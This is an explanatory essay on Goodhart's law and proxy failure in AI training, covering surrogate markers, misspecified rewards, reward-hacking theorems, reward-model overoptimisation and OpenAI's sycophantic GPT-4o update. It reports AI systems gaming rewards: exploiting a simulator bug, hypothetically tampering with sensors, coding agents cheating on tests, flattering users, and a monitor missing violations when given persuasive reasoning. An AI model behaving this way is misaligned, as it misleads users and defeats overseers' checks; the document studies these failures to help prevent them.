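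The multiplication would be valid if no unmeasured factor influenced both the heartbeat and survival. Since researchers can rarely be sure of that, Yin and colleagues derive a safer check for cases where the treatment works only through the surrogate. The surrogate's effect on the outcome must exceed a threshold that researchers can calculate from available data. In the example, the threshold is about 0.37 and the effect is 0.30, so the drug correctly fails the check.

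A strong correlation gives no protection either. Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules*, studied what happens when people use a surrogate to decide whom to treat. In one version of their example,

surrogate = treatment + 10 × health + noise

outcome = −treatment + 10 × health + noise,

where treatment and health are each 0 or 1 with equal odds, and each noise term has a variance of 1. The surrogate and the outcome have a correlation of 0.94, because healthy people score well on both. But the treatment raises everyone's surrogate by one point and lowers everyone's outcome by one point. A rule that maximises the surrogate treats everybody and harms everybody.

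The correlation came from differences between people, which the treatment could not affect. Something similar can happen with chatbot ratings. Easy questions tend to get helpful replies and a thumbs-up, and hard ones tend to get neither. Ratings may therefore correlate well with helpfulness across questions but still be a poor guide to which of two replies to the same question is better. In RLHF, raters compare replies to the same prompt, which avoids this problem.

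Xu and colleagues add a case in which the treatment helps everyone on both measures, but there is only enough for half the population. Suppose it raises the surrogate by 5 points in one half and 3 in the other, and raises the outcome by 1 point in the first half and 3 in the second. Someone who uses the surrogate to choose patients would treat the first half and raise the outcome by 1 point per treated patient, whereas choosing patients at random would raise it by 2 on average.

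Evidence can only partly settle these questions. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, point out that nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment, so no trial can establish some of the facts that make a surrogate valid. They also warn that a surrogate may work in one population and not in another. Evidence against a surrogate may also fail to carry over. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* criticizes doctors for extending the CAST result from heart attack survivors to people with quite different heart conditions, whom the trial had not studied.

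In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, Manheim considers causal mistakes harder to avoid than mistakes about extreme values. A cautious designer can stop optimising before the scores get extreme. But someone who kills birds to protect a crop, without knowing that the birds also eat pests, may do damage with the first step. He thinks that telling an AI system to keep its side effects small doesn't solve this, because the system would predict the side effects with the same mistaken model.

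### What the proxy leaves out stays as it was

An *unmentioned feature* is something the target depends on but the proxy leaves out. Almost every proxy has some. They do no harm while they stay at their old level, so a designer who leaves one out is assuming that optimisation won't change it. The Bank of England made this kind of assumption when it expected demand for money to stay stable, because its equation had no term for how hard banks were bidding for deposits.

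Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, produced such failures on purpose. They trained AI systems in simulations where they knew the true objective, and gave each system a flawed version of it as a reward. In one simulation, the system set the level of social distancing during an epidemic. Its reward counted public health and the economic burden of restrictions, but not their political cost. Larger networks learned to tighten the rules earlier than smaller ones, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. But this imposed strict rules when the public could see few signs of disease, and the true objective penalised the political cost of doing so.

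Another system gave insulin to a simulated diabetic patient. Its reward counted the risk of dangerous blood sugar levels but not the cost of treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk but used so much more insulin, at $0.32 a unit, that treatment cost more overall, even after the savings from fewer emergency visits at $1,350 each. The treatment got worse for a patient who struggles to pay for insulin but better for one with generous insurance, so whether the reward failed depends on whose target it was meant to represent.

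A proxy can also leave out some places. If a city measures traffic speed only on its highways, it can improve the figure by pushing congestion onto local streets.

A feature that the proxy omits may also improve without being rewarded. In an Atari game where the player flies a plane up a river, Pan and colleagues rewarded survival and penalised shooting, and took the game's own score as the true objective. Although players normally score by shooting things, the score rose because planes that survived longer passed more checkpoints, which also earned points. But some of the systems survived by using a bug in the simulator that let them hold the plane still at the start of the level while the clock kept running.

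### Nobody works on the number itself

A designer usually gets a proxy's value from a reading, such as a mark in a register or a signal from a sensor. Integrity is the assumption that the reading changes only when the thing it measures changes. Manheim and Garrabrant's plainest example of a violation is a teacher who alters the grades. The grades change although the pupils' knowledge has not, so they no longer measure what the pupils know.

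Integrity held in CAST, because the drugs really did suppress the extra heartbeats and nobody tampered with the measurements. When integrity fails, somebody manipulates the number itself, usually somebody who gains from it. In a well-known story, which may not be true, British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began to breed them. Manheim and Garrabrant treat the reward as an addition to what people already wanted. People then look for anything that raises the count, including causes that the officials had ignored because those causes had never varied. Nobody bred cobras before the reward, so a dead cobra was good evidence of one fewer in the wild.

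Campbell's law is about the same assumption, and it suggests worrying most about the indicators that affect the most important decisions. A score that a teacher uses only to plan next week's lessons is probably safe, but the scores in Texarkana determined how much the contractors earned.

AI systems can violate the integrity assumption without any intention to deceive, because training reinforces whatever raises the score. *Concept Extrapolation* (2023) describes a hypothetical AI system that must minimise atmospheric carbon dioxide, as measured by a network of sensors. The system could satisfy that objective by interfering with the sensors, which would probably be much easier than changing the atmosphere. Coding agents that cheat on their tests are a real example.

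### The target keeps its meaning in new situations

There isn't always a fact about how much of the target an outcome contains, though the assumptions so far depend on there being one. Words like "helpful" and "honourable" each cover several things that usually occur together, but in an unfamiliar situation some can be present without the others.

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong uses the term *model splintering* for what happens when concepts that worked in one model of the world break down in another. If the concept is a goal or a value, he calls it *value splintering*. For example, people once treated honour as a single quality, but a modern reader would divide it into several, such as keeping promises and defending one's reputation. It is unclear which of these an instruction to act honourably should now refer to.

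The target of a chatbot can divide in the same way. When someone asks for the boiling point of ethanol, the reply they asked for is also the one that benefits them and the one they would approve of on reflection. When an AI agent manages someone's money and correspondence for a year, these three can differ a great deal, and calling them all "helpful" no longer settles what the agent should do.

More feedback can solve this problem when people know what they want in the new situation but the system hasn't learned it. Sometimes, though, people haven't decided what they want. Raters will still choose an answer if a developer asks them to, but their answers would be guesses about a question that someone has to decide first.

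*Concept Extrapolation* uses the term value splintering more broadly, to include cases where a system has learned the wrong cue. It mentions a classifier that seemed good at detecting collapsed lungs on X-rays but had in fact learned to detect chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. This problem differs from the one with honour because everyone still agreed on what a collapsed lung was.

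### Training yields a system that pursues the stated objective

Designers often talk as if a system trained on a reward will try to get that reward. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, call this the *objective satisfaction assumption*. In their strict version, the trained model has to be one of the best possible solutions to the stated objective across all the situations that it will meet in use. They use a standard result to list what can go wrong:

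shortfall from the best solution = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error.

Approximation error arises because a network of limited size cannot represent every possible solution. Estimation error arises because the training data are only a sample of the situations in which people will use the system. Optimisation error arises because training stops before it finds the best solution the network and data allow. None of the three can be negative, so the assumption holds only if all of them are zero. Maier and colleagues conclude that the assumption is almost certainly false for any real system, however well the designers wrote the objective.

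That conclusion is correct but less alarming than it sounds, because few designers need the best possible solution. A spam filter that makes a few random mistakes is still useful. Optimisation error can even help. Developers sometimes stop training early on purpose, and a system that optimises a flawed proxy less thoroughly may do less damage.

Estimation error is the most worrying of the three because it can leave a system competently pursuing an unintended goal. *Concept Extrapolation* describes agents that learned to play CoinRun, a computer game in which the player earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved it, the agents tended to ignore it and run to the right. Reaching the coin and running to the right had earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward could not distinguish between the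 two goals, and more levels of the same kind would not have helped.

Faithful training is the only one of the seven assumptions that connects the system to the proxy, while the others connect the proxy to the target. In Jackson and Zave's terms, it corresponds to the machine meeting its specification, which the designer of a trained network has to treat as an assumption.

### How the kinds overlap

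Two schemes classify these failures, though neither covers everything. Manheim and Garrabrant sorted them by how optimisation breaks the relation between a measure and a goal. Besides the regressional and extremal variants, they describe a *causal* one, in which the designer's own intervention breaks the relation, and an *adversarial* one, in which somebody with different goals breaks it. Pan and colleagues sorted their flawed rewards by how the formula differs from the true objective. A *misweighting* error gives the right quantities the wrong weights, an *ontological* error replaces a quantity with a different one meant to capture the same idea, and a *scope* error measures the right quantity over too small an area or too short a time.

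| Assumption | Variant of Goodhart's law | Type of misspecified reward |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformity | Regressional, in part | No direct match |
| Range | Regressional, extremal | No direct match |
| Causation | Causal | Ontological |
| Background | Extremal or causal | Misweighting, ontological, scope |
| Integrity | Adversarial, sometimes causal | No direct match |
| Stable meaning | No direct match | No direct match |
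| Faithful training | No direct match | No direct match |

The uniformity assumption has only a loose match in Manheim and Garrabrant. They discuss measures with an additional cause that the designer ignored, as health costs also depended on access to care, but they treat it as extra noise. In the health study, access to care differed consistently between two groups, and it did so before anyone optimised anything. Misweighting belongs under background assumptions because a feature given too little weight is partly left out.

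Some types of reward error did more harm than others in Pan and colleagues' experiments. As the networks grew larger, performance on the true objective fell with one of the four misweighted rewards, three of the four ontological ones and the only one with a scope error. Leaving something out or replacing it may therefore be more dangerous than misweighting it, though nine rewards are too few to be confident. One of the other misweighted rewards, in the Atari game, did no harm as the networks grew but did cause harm after longer training.

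A single failure can also fit several of the seven kinds. In one of the traffic simulations, an AI system controlled a car that had to merge onto a busy highway. The true objective was a short average commute, and the reward was a high average speed. Larger networks learned to stop the car on the ramp. Highway traffic no longer had to slow down for it, so average speed rose, but the average commute got longer because the people on the ramp were stuck. This breaks the causal assumption that faster traffic means shorter journeys. It is also a background failure, since the reward didn't account for whether cars could join the highway at all. And it is a failure of uniformity, since average speed is a much poorer measure of journeys for people on the ramp. In practice, the label matters less than finding a statement that someone can check, such as "every car that reaches the ramp gets onto the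 highway".

Some kinds of assumption tend to fail together, as Manheim and Garrabrant also say of their variants. Range and background are the most common pair, because pushing a score far beyond its usual values takes a system into situations where previously constant conditions change. Uniformity and causation failed together in the surrogate paradox, where a steady heartbeat was linked to survival in one group but hardly at all in the other, and the drug mostly steadied heartbeats in the second group. Stable meaning and faithful training both tend to fail when a system meets something new. A developer who sees strange behaviour in a new situation has to find out which of the two failed, because developers can use better training data to correct a system that learned the wrong cue, but not to decide what people ought to want.

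The list can also help designers find gaps in an existing argument. The satisfaction argument for a chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings had four assumptions, called prediction, reporting, coverage and judgement. Coverage is a uniformity assumption, prediction is largely a range assumption, and judgement is mostly a causal one. Reporting also involves uniformity if some people press the button out of politeness. The argument leaves out the background assumption that replies do not become less accurate as they become more popular, and the integrity assumption that the model will not learn to ask its users for a thumbs-up.

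## Does strong optimisation always break a proxy?

Some researchers argue that hard enough optimisation will ruin almost any proxy that leaves something out. The argument has four premises:

1. The proxy omits features that the target depends on.
2. Resources are limited, so past some point one feature can improve only at the expense of another.
3. A strong optimiser sacrifices the features that the proxy omits.
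4. The target loses more from the sacrifice than it gains from the higher score.

The first premise is true of nearly every proxy in use. The other three hold in some situations and fail in others.

### A theorem about neglected features

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), prove a version of the argument. Their model describes the world as a list of numbers, one for each feature that people care about. A utility function turns the list into a single measure of how good things are. They assume that:

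- raising any feature makes things better if the others stay the same;
- raising any feature also costs something, and the total cost cannot exceed a fixed limit;
- each feature has a floor below which it cannot fall;
- the proxy depends on only some of the features, and rises with each of them;
- the optimiser can move the world to any state within the limit, and keeps going until the proxy is as high as it can be.

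Under these assumptions, if the optimisation settles on a final state, every unmentioned feature is at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the optimiser could lower it a little without changing the proxy, then use the freed resources on a feature that the proxy includes. The proxy would then rise, so it could not have been at its maximum.

In their example, the designers of a content recommendation system care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100, so an even split gives 5 each, or 20 in total. But the designers reward only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. If diversity and well-being can fall to zero, the system ends up with about 7.1 each for revenue and engagement, a total of 14.1. If the system had started with 3 each for revenue and engagement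 and 6 each for diversity and well-being, its total would have fallen from 18 to 14.1.

A feature at its floor does not necessarily make the world worse, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also ask when harm is certain. Their answer uses a condition that Neth calls Compactness. It requires that, for any level of utility, the set of states that reach that level within the cost limit is closed and bounded, ignoring the floors. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction either exceeds the cost limit or takes utility below the chosen level. If Compactness holds, optimising any incomplete proxy will eventually push utility down to any given level, provided that some unmentioned feature has a low enough floor. If it does not hold, there is no such general guarantee. The condition is plausible when each additional unit of a feature brings less benefit for its cost.

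### Where the harm begins

Neth uses a smaller example to criticise this condition. Two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y), count equally, so true utility is x + y. Neither can fall below zero, and the cost limit is

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

In the best feasible state, 2^x and 2^y are both 10, so x and y are each about 3.32 and true utility is about 6.64. Beauty (y) is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone. The proxy is highest when y is zero, which leaves 2^x = 19 and makes both x and true utility about 4.25.

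The table follows an optimiser that starts at (3, 3) and leaves y alone until it reaches the cost limit.

| | x (the proxy) | y | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Reaches the cost limit | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Back to the starting utility | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

True utility rises at first because there are spare resources. Along the limit, each further gain in x lowers y by more than the one before, and the last quarter of a point of x lowers y by two points. Stopping at x = 4 would have achieved 94% of the highest possible score and lost nothing compared with the start.

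Full optimisation from (2, 2) leads to the same final state, but that state is now an improvement, from 4 to 4.25. Compactness holds in both cases, so it isn't enough to distinguish the harmful one from the harmless one. Neth argues that the condition is too weak in this respect. It guarantees harm only if the floor is low enough, and from (2, 2) a floor of zero is too high. If y could fall to −1, the proxy's maximum would be worth only about 3.3, and optimisation from (2, 2) would also do harm.

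Compactness is also too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit. If utility can never fall below some level, every feasible state has at least that much utility, and without the floors the set of feasible states is unbounded. But a lower limit on utility does not prevent harm. Neth uses the logistic function to map x + y into the range between 0 and 1. This keeps the ranking of states the same, so optimising x from (3, 3) is as harmful as before, but Compactness now fails.

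Neth proposes two other conditions:

- **Minimal Balance:** every best affordable state has at least one unmentioned feature above its floor. Since maximising the proxy pushes all of them to their floors, it cannot reach a best state.
- **Actual Balance:** some unmentioned feature is above its floor now, and every affordable state with that feature at its floor is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy then leaves the world worse off than it started.

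In the example, Minimal Balance holds wherever the optimiser starts, because y is 3.32 in the best state. Actual Balance holds when the optimiser starts at (3, 3), because no feasible state without beauty has a value above 4.25, but it fails when the optimiser starts at (2, 2).

Either condition can be false. If two features always take the same resources to increase, and the measured one is always worth twice as much, the best plan is to put all the resources into the measured one, and optimising the proxy produces that plan. Neth finds Actual Balance plausible for many real targets. For example, a university department that rewards the number of publications could not make up for papers of no significance by publishing more of them. But whether Actual Balance holds depends on the target, so a designer has to check it for each feature that the proxy leaves out.

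The second premise also needs care, because a capable optimiser may raise the limit. If it found more efficient methods that raised the limit from 20 to 80, the proxy's maximum would be worth 6.3, slightly better than the start at (3, 3). Neth also points out that these theorems describe only where optimisation ends, not how soon the harm begins.

### Can the optimiser separate the things people value?

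The third premise follows from the assumption that an optimiser can change each feature separately. But real systems choose actions, and one action usually changes many features at once. A restaurant that wants customers to return will generally have to serve better food. In Pan and colleagues' Atari experiment, rewarding survival also raised the game's score.

The more of the target a proxy covers, the harder it is to raise the proxy while damaging the rest of the target. For example, a weak chatbot is unlikely to satisfy a chemist without getting the chemistry right. So at any given level of capability, a proxy can be somewhat wrong and still produce good results.

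However, this margin shrinks as systems become more capable, because they find actions that separate features that used to occur together. A strong chatbot may be able to write a wrong answer that convinces the chemist. In several of Pan and colleagues' simulations, larger networks found harmful strategies that smaller ones had missed. Methods for learning what people want may also improve, which would make the proxy more accurate. Whether the proxy stays within the margin depends on whether these methods improve faster than the systems' capabilities, and no theorem determines this.

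### Harm needs a good starting point

In *Constructing Goodhart*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth looks for a simple model in which optimising an almost-correct proxy is worse than not optimising at all. He finds the task "surprisingly non-trivial". Adding random noise to the target is usually not enough, because the highest-scoring outcomes still tend to be good.

His next example is an old story about Soviet factories that had to produce as many nails as possible and made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. The value of the output depends on the number, size and strength of the nails. Adding machines changes only the number, so the nail count is a good guide to how many machines to use. But it is a bad guide to choosing a mould, because a smaller mould makes more nails by making each one smaller.

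Even the choice of mould does not always do harm. A mould picked at random might make nails too big to use, and a smaller one would then improve both number and size. Wentworth argues that real factories are seldom in this position, because managers have usually made the improvements that nobody objects to. After that, they can increase one good thing only by giving up some of another, a situation economists call Pareto-optimal. Raising the nail count from there must reduce size or strength, and does net harm once it passes the best balance.

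A proxy is therefore more dangerous in a system that already works well. Almost any sensible reward can greatly improve a language model that has only been pretrained. GPT-4o was already a popular assistant when OpenAI added the thumbs-up signal, so there was more good behaviour for the signal to damage.

### When noise alone makes a proxy useless

Wentworth's point about noise depends on how often extreme errors occur. In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Thomas and Kwa (2023) treat the score as the target plus an independent error, and study the effect of selecting for ever higher scores. The result depends on the *tails* of the target and error distributions, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare in each.

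A bell curve has light tails. Of the values that are at least four standard deviations above average, fewer than 1% are at least five above. When both the target and the error follow bell curves, a very high score usually combines a fairly high target with a fairly high error, because an extreme value of either alone would be much rarer. This is why a higher score still predicted a higher target in Manheim and Garrabrant's example.

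Extreme values are much more common in a heavy-tailed distribution than in a bell curve. Suppose that the target follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, while the error exceeds any large number t with probability 1/t². The error exceeds 10 once in a hundred tries, but the target does so less than once in 10²³. A score above 10 therefore almost certainly comes from a large error, and the target is likely to be close to its average.

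Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general versions of both results. If the error has sufficiently heavier tails than the target, the expected target falls back to its average as the required score rises. If the error's tails are light enough and the target has no upper limit, the expected target grows without limit.

Developers often try to contain errors in a reward model by penalising KL divergence, which keeps the trained model close to the original. Kwa and colleagues show that this can fail when the errors are heavy-tailed. With the error distribution above, the original model produces a reply with an error over 1,000 once in a million tries. If training raised that to once in a hundred, the average score would rise by at least about 10 points, with a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats. If the trained model instead produced errors over a million once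 in 100,000 tries, the average score would rise by just as much, with a KL divergence of about 0.00015 nats. The penalty can therefore be close to zero while the score is very high and the replies are no better than before.

The researchers tested two small open reward models for heavy tails. When one of them scored 16,000 passages from a chat model, the scores roughly followed a bell curve. The pattern was less clear for random text. A search for text that would fool this reward model also found nothing very effective. Using the best example 1% of the time would require more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03 points. This suggests that the errors have light tails, although the researchers could observe only the scores, not the errors. They warn that future reward models may differ.

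These proofs mostly assume that the error is independent of the target, which the researchers think is unrealistic. Under that assumption, selecting for a high score is never worse on average than choosing at random. Without it, selection can do harm even if the raters are unbiased. Suppose half of all plans are modest ones worth +1, which raters score exactly. The other half are ambitious ones worth −1, which raters overrate or underrate by 10 points with equal odds. The raters are right on average about both kinds, but the plans with the highest score, 9, are all ambitious ones that make things worse.

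### Hackable, harmful and catastrophic

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues look for a much stronger guarantee, that raising the proxy can never reduce the true reward. They call a proxy *hackable* if there are two policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders.

One example in the paper is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which its owner values equally. A proxy that gives one point each for the attic and the bedroom, and nothing for the kitchen, is unhackable. A higher-scoring set of rooms always has at least one more room from the attic and the bedroom than a lower-scoring set, so the lower-scoring set can't be worth more to the owner, even if only it includes the kitchen. But a proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms, which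 the owner would prefer.

Even the first proxy becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Compare a robot that always cleans only the attic with one that cleans the attic 90% of the time and the kitchen every time. The first robot scores 1 on the proxy and the second scores 0.9, but their true rewards are 1 and 1.9. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a system can mix its actions in any proportions, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, apart from trivial cases where either reward is the same for every policy. The same is true if we consider only policies that score close to the proxy's maximum. However, for any finite list of policies that do not all behave alike, there is a non-trivial unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward.

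This does not prove that every proxy will fail. As Skalse and colleagues write, "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". In the example with random actions, a robot that fully optimised the proxy would clean both the attic and the bedroom every time, which is worth 2, more than either of the policies that showed the proxy to be hackable. The definition counts any misranked pair of policies, including pairs that training would never reach. Skalse and colleagues observe that a dishwashing robot is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning its job, so it hardly matters if the proxy gives that policy a low score.

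*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a definition closer to what a designer would worry about. It counts a system as reward hacking only if optimising the proxy earns less true reward than some base policy. For a self-driving car, the base policy could be typical human driving.

Doing worse than the base policy is still not necessarily a catastrophe. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, give the example of a robot that knocks over a vase. They measure how bad an outcome is using two reference points. The *baseline value* is what would happen if nobody deployed the agent. The *orthogonal value* is the value of a world that develops in a way unrelated to what people want. In the building game Minecraft, the baseline might be a city that a player has been improving for a long time, and the orthogonal value that of a landscape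 of random blocks. An outcome is catastrophic to degree η, a number from 0 to 1, if

value ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value.

In one of their toy examples, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. An agent that achieved 3.9 would be catastrophic to degree one half, because it would have destroyed half the difference. Thomas and Kwa's "catastrophic Goodhart" is much milder, since it means that optimisation achieves nothing, not that it destroys what people already have.

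### Why the true reward turns down

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why true reward often rises and then falls as a proxy is optimised. It represents each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and a reward is a direction in which the optimiser tries to move as far as it can.

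A walk across a walled field shows the idea in two dimensions. Suppose the proxy points due east and the true reward points 60 degrees north of east. Before the walker reaches a wall, each step east gains half a step of true reward, since cos 60° is 0.5. A wall then forces the walker to turn 40 degrees to the south. Each step along the wall still gains 0.77 of a step on the proxy, but it loses 0.17 of a step of true reward because the walker is now heading 100 degrees away from it. In a real system, a wall is a limit on some behaviour. For example, a system that has stopped taking a particular action cannot take it any less often.

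Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for when to stop training. The designer estimates θ, the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of change in behaviour falls below sin θ times its gain in the open. Here θ is 60° and sin θ is 0.87, so the walker stops at the wall, where the gain would drop to 0.77.

This rule is deliberately pessimistic. If the true reward had pointed 60 degrees south of east, following the wall would have taken the walker almost exactly in that direction. The designer knows only the size of the angle, so the rule stops the walker in both cases.

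The researchers tested these ideas in small artificial environments with randomly generated rewards. True reward fell at some point in 19.3% of the experiments. The stopping rule prevented every fall but lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. Designers of real systems do not choose proxies at random, so the 19.3% does not estimate how often true reward would fall in practice. The guarantee depends on the angle θ, and a designer who underestimates it may do no better than one who never stops early.

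### What happens with language models

The best-known measurements of this rise and fall come from a GPT-3-era paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The researchers needed far more judgements than they could afford to collect from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on these labels to predict its choices. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and tracked the gold score.

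The gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the curves that fitted best were

best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d),

where α and β depend on the reward model. The first curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at d = α/β. Going to four times the best KL divergence therefore wipes out the whole gain. For reinforcement learning it takes about 7.4 times, if the formula holds that far.

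Larger reward models and more data led to better gold scores, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Penalising KL divergence had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier. Gao and colleagues also found that a larger language model gained less from optimisation than a smaller one but peaked at nearly the same divergence. This is some evidence against the idea that a more capable system always breaks its proxy sooner, though they compared only two sizes. They also point out that independent, normally distributed noise could not have caused the gold score to fall, because the score would then have kept rising.

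These experiments tested only the prediction assumption in the chatbot's satisfaction argument, not the judgement assumption, because the gold scores came from a network trained to predict human choices.

Later work found the same problem, with similar curves, in some newer methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), used GPT-4's judgements as the truth and found that the formula for reinforcement learning curves fitted these methods too.

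Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how far a developer can push with a given amount of data. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(ln M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and K is the KL divergence in nats. More optimisation helps until K reaches roughly ln M. Beyond that, the comparisons do not contain enough information to identify better replies, and further optimisation risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

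Aouad and colleagues tested the data part of the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gain closely followed √(ln M), even when random noise changed about a third of the labels. For the smallest reward model, ln M without the square root fitted about equally well. In either case, the gain grows slowly with more data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln M) by only 40%, and doubling the useful KL divergence requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from a thousand to a million. They have not yet tested the formula with human raters.

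### When a proxy is safe to push, and how far

A designer can safely maximise a proxy if optimisation leaves everything else unchanged. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the unmentioned features stay exactly as they were, and the proxy values the remaining features as the true utility does, then every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. This is the background assumption in mathematical form. Wentworth's nail factory example shows another way to satisfy it. A proxy is a safe guide to a decision that can affect the target only through the proxy, as the number of machines affects value only through the number of nails.

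Other conditions allow less, or depend on facts that are harder to check.

| What the designer knows | How far to push | What would make this unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation cannot change the omitted features | To the maximum | The system finds an action that changes them |
| The decision affects the target only through the proxy | To the maximum | Another route to the target appears |
| The system chooses from a fixed list, which the proxy ranks correctly | To the maximum | Somebody adds an option, or the system can mix options |
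| Errors are independent of the target and have light tails | To the maximum, expecting less than the score suggests | Errors are larger for some kinds of output, or extreme ones are common |
| The angle between proxy and true reward is at most θ | Until the proxy's gain falls below the sin θ threshold | The real angle is larger |
| A reward model learned from M comparisons | To a KL divergence of roughly ln M | The raters' choices are a poor guide to the target |

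If none of these conditions holds, the designer has to decide whether the proxy is worth using at all. Neth compares the best achievable state with the state the proxy leads to. In the example of happiness and beauty, the difference is about 2.4 points of true utility, so measuring beauty and optimising both would be worthwhile if the measurement reduced true utility by no more than that. If the designer cannot measure beauty, the remaining option is to optimise gently and stop when true utility starts to fall, which works only if somebody can detect the fall.

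## Why the failures go unnoticed, and what reveals them

In a *silent failure*, a linking assumption becomes false while the proxy keeps improving. The fall in the target can be hard to detect because everyone is watching the proxy. If a recommendation system slowly makes its users miserable, for example, its operators may see only record engagement figures. The Warsaw accident was not silent, since anyone could see the aircraft leave the runway.

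### A factor that never varied leaves no trace

Suppose the value of an outcome is x + 2y. The designer can measure x and has records of how valuable past outcomes were, but has never thought about y. For every past outcome, y was 10, while x ranged from 1 to 4, so the value was always x + 20. A line with a slope of 1 would fit the records perfectly, so the designer reasonably chooses x as the proxy.

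But x and y use the same resources, and their sum cannot exceed 20. The table shows an optimiser that starts at x = 2 and keeps y fixed until the resources run out.

| | x (the proxy) | y | Value (x + 2y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 10 | 22 |
| Resources run out | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Back to the starting value | 18 | 2 | 22 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Up to x = 10, the optimisation increases the value. After that, each extra unit of x takes away one unit of y, which is worth twice as much, so the value falls by one while the proxy keeps rising.

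More records from the same period would not have helped, because y never changed during it. They would fit the formula equally well whether y were worth 2, nothing or 50. The designer could not have worked out when to stop from Goodhart's law, either. If the limit had been 12 instead of 20, the value would have fallen from the first step, and if y had been worth half as much as x, x = 20 would have been the best choice. In each case the records would show the same one-for-one relation between x and value. The Bank of England's records had the same gap in 1970, since they came from years when banks did not bid hard for deposits.

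### A check that shares the assumption

Developers run further tests before they release a system, but a test can expose a false assumption only if it does not depend on that assumption. Suppose two checks each miss one bad model in ten. Only one bad model in a hundred gets past both if their mistakes are independent, but one in ten still does if they miss the same models for the same reason.

OpenAI had many checks in place before it updated GPT-4o in April 2025. The AI newsletter Interconnects puts the number of signals in the hundreds. Offline evaluations used fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. Safety evaluations mostly tested whether the model would help malicious users. Experienced staff talked to the model in sessions they called "vibe checks". An A/B test gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences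 and usage with those of people using the old one.

According to OpenAI's review, the offline evaluations generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour, and the A/B test suggested that users liked the new model. But the A/B test relied on the same judgement assumption as the new thumbs-up signal, that a reply which pleases people at the time also helps them. A model that had learned to flatter would therefore do well in the A/B test. Offline evaluations could have avoided this assumption, but none of those used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

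Some expert testers warned that the model "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly name sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk for a while, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed this vague unease against good numbers and went with the numbers, which it later called the wrong decision.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

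OpenAI then promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when the A/B results look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, promised to give hands-on testing more weight, and planned an extra trial phase for volunteers. The sycophancy tests address the failure that had just happened, while giving testers more weight could also help with failures that nobody has thought to measure.

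When one AI system monitors another, the monitor can also share the other system's weaknesses. The Brazilian magazine Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations by the related model GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of the records that contained a violation, and 51% when it also received GPT-6 Astra's full written reasoning. The institute warns that models from one family may have similar blind spots, but that would not by itself explain why the monitor did worse with the reasoning. A convincing justification may have made some violations look acceptable. OpenAI has not published an explanation or the number of records, and in other researchers' tests, reading the reasoning helped monitors catch problems.

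### Optimisation leaves the tested ground

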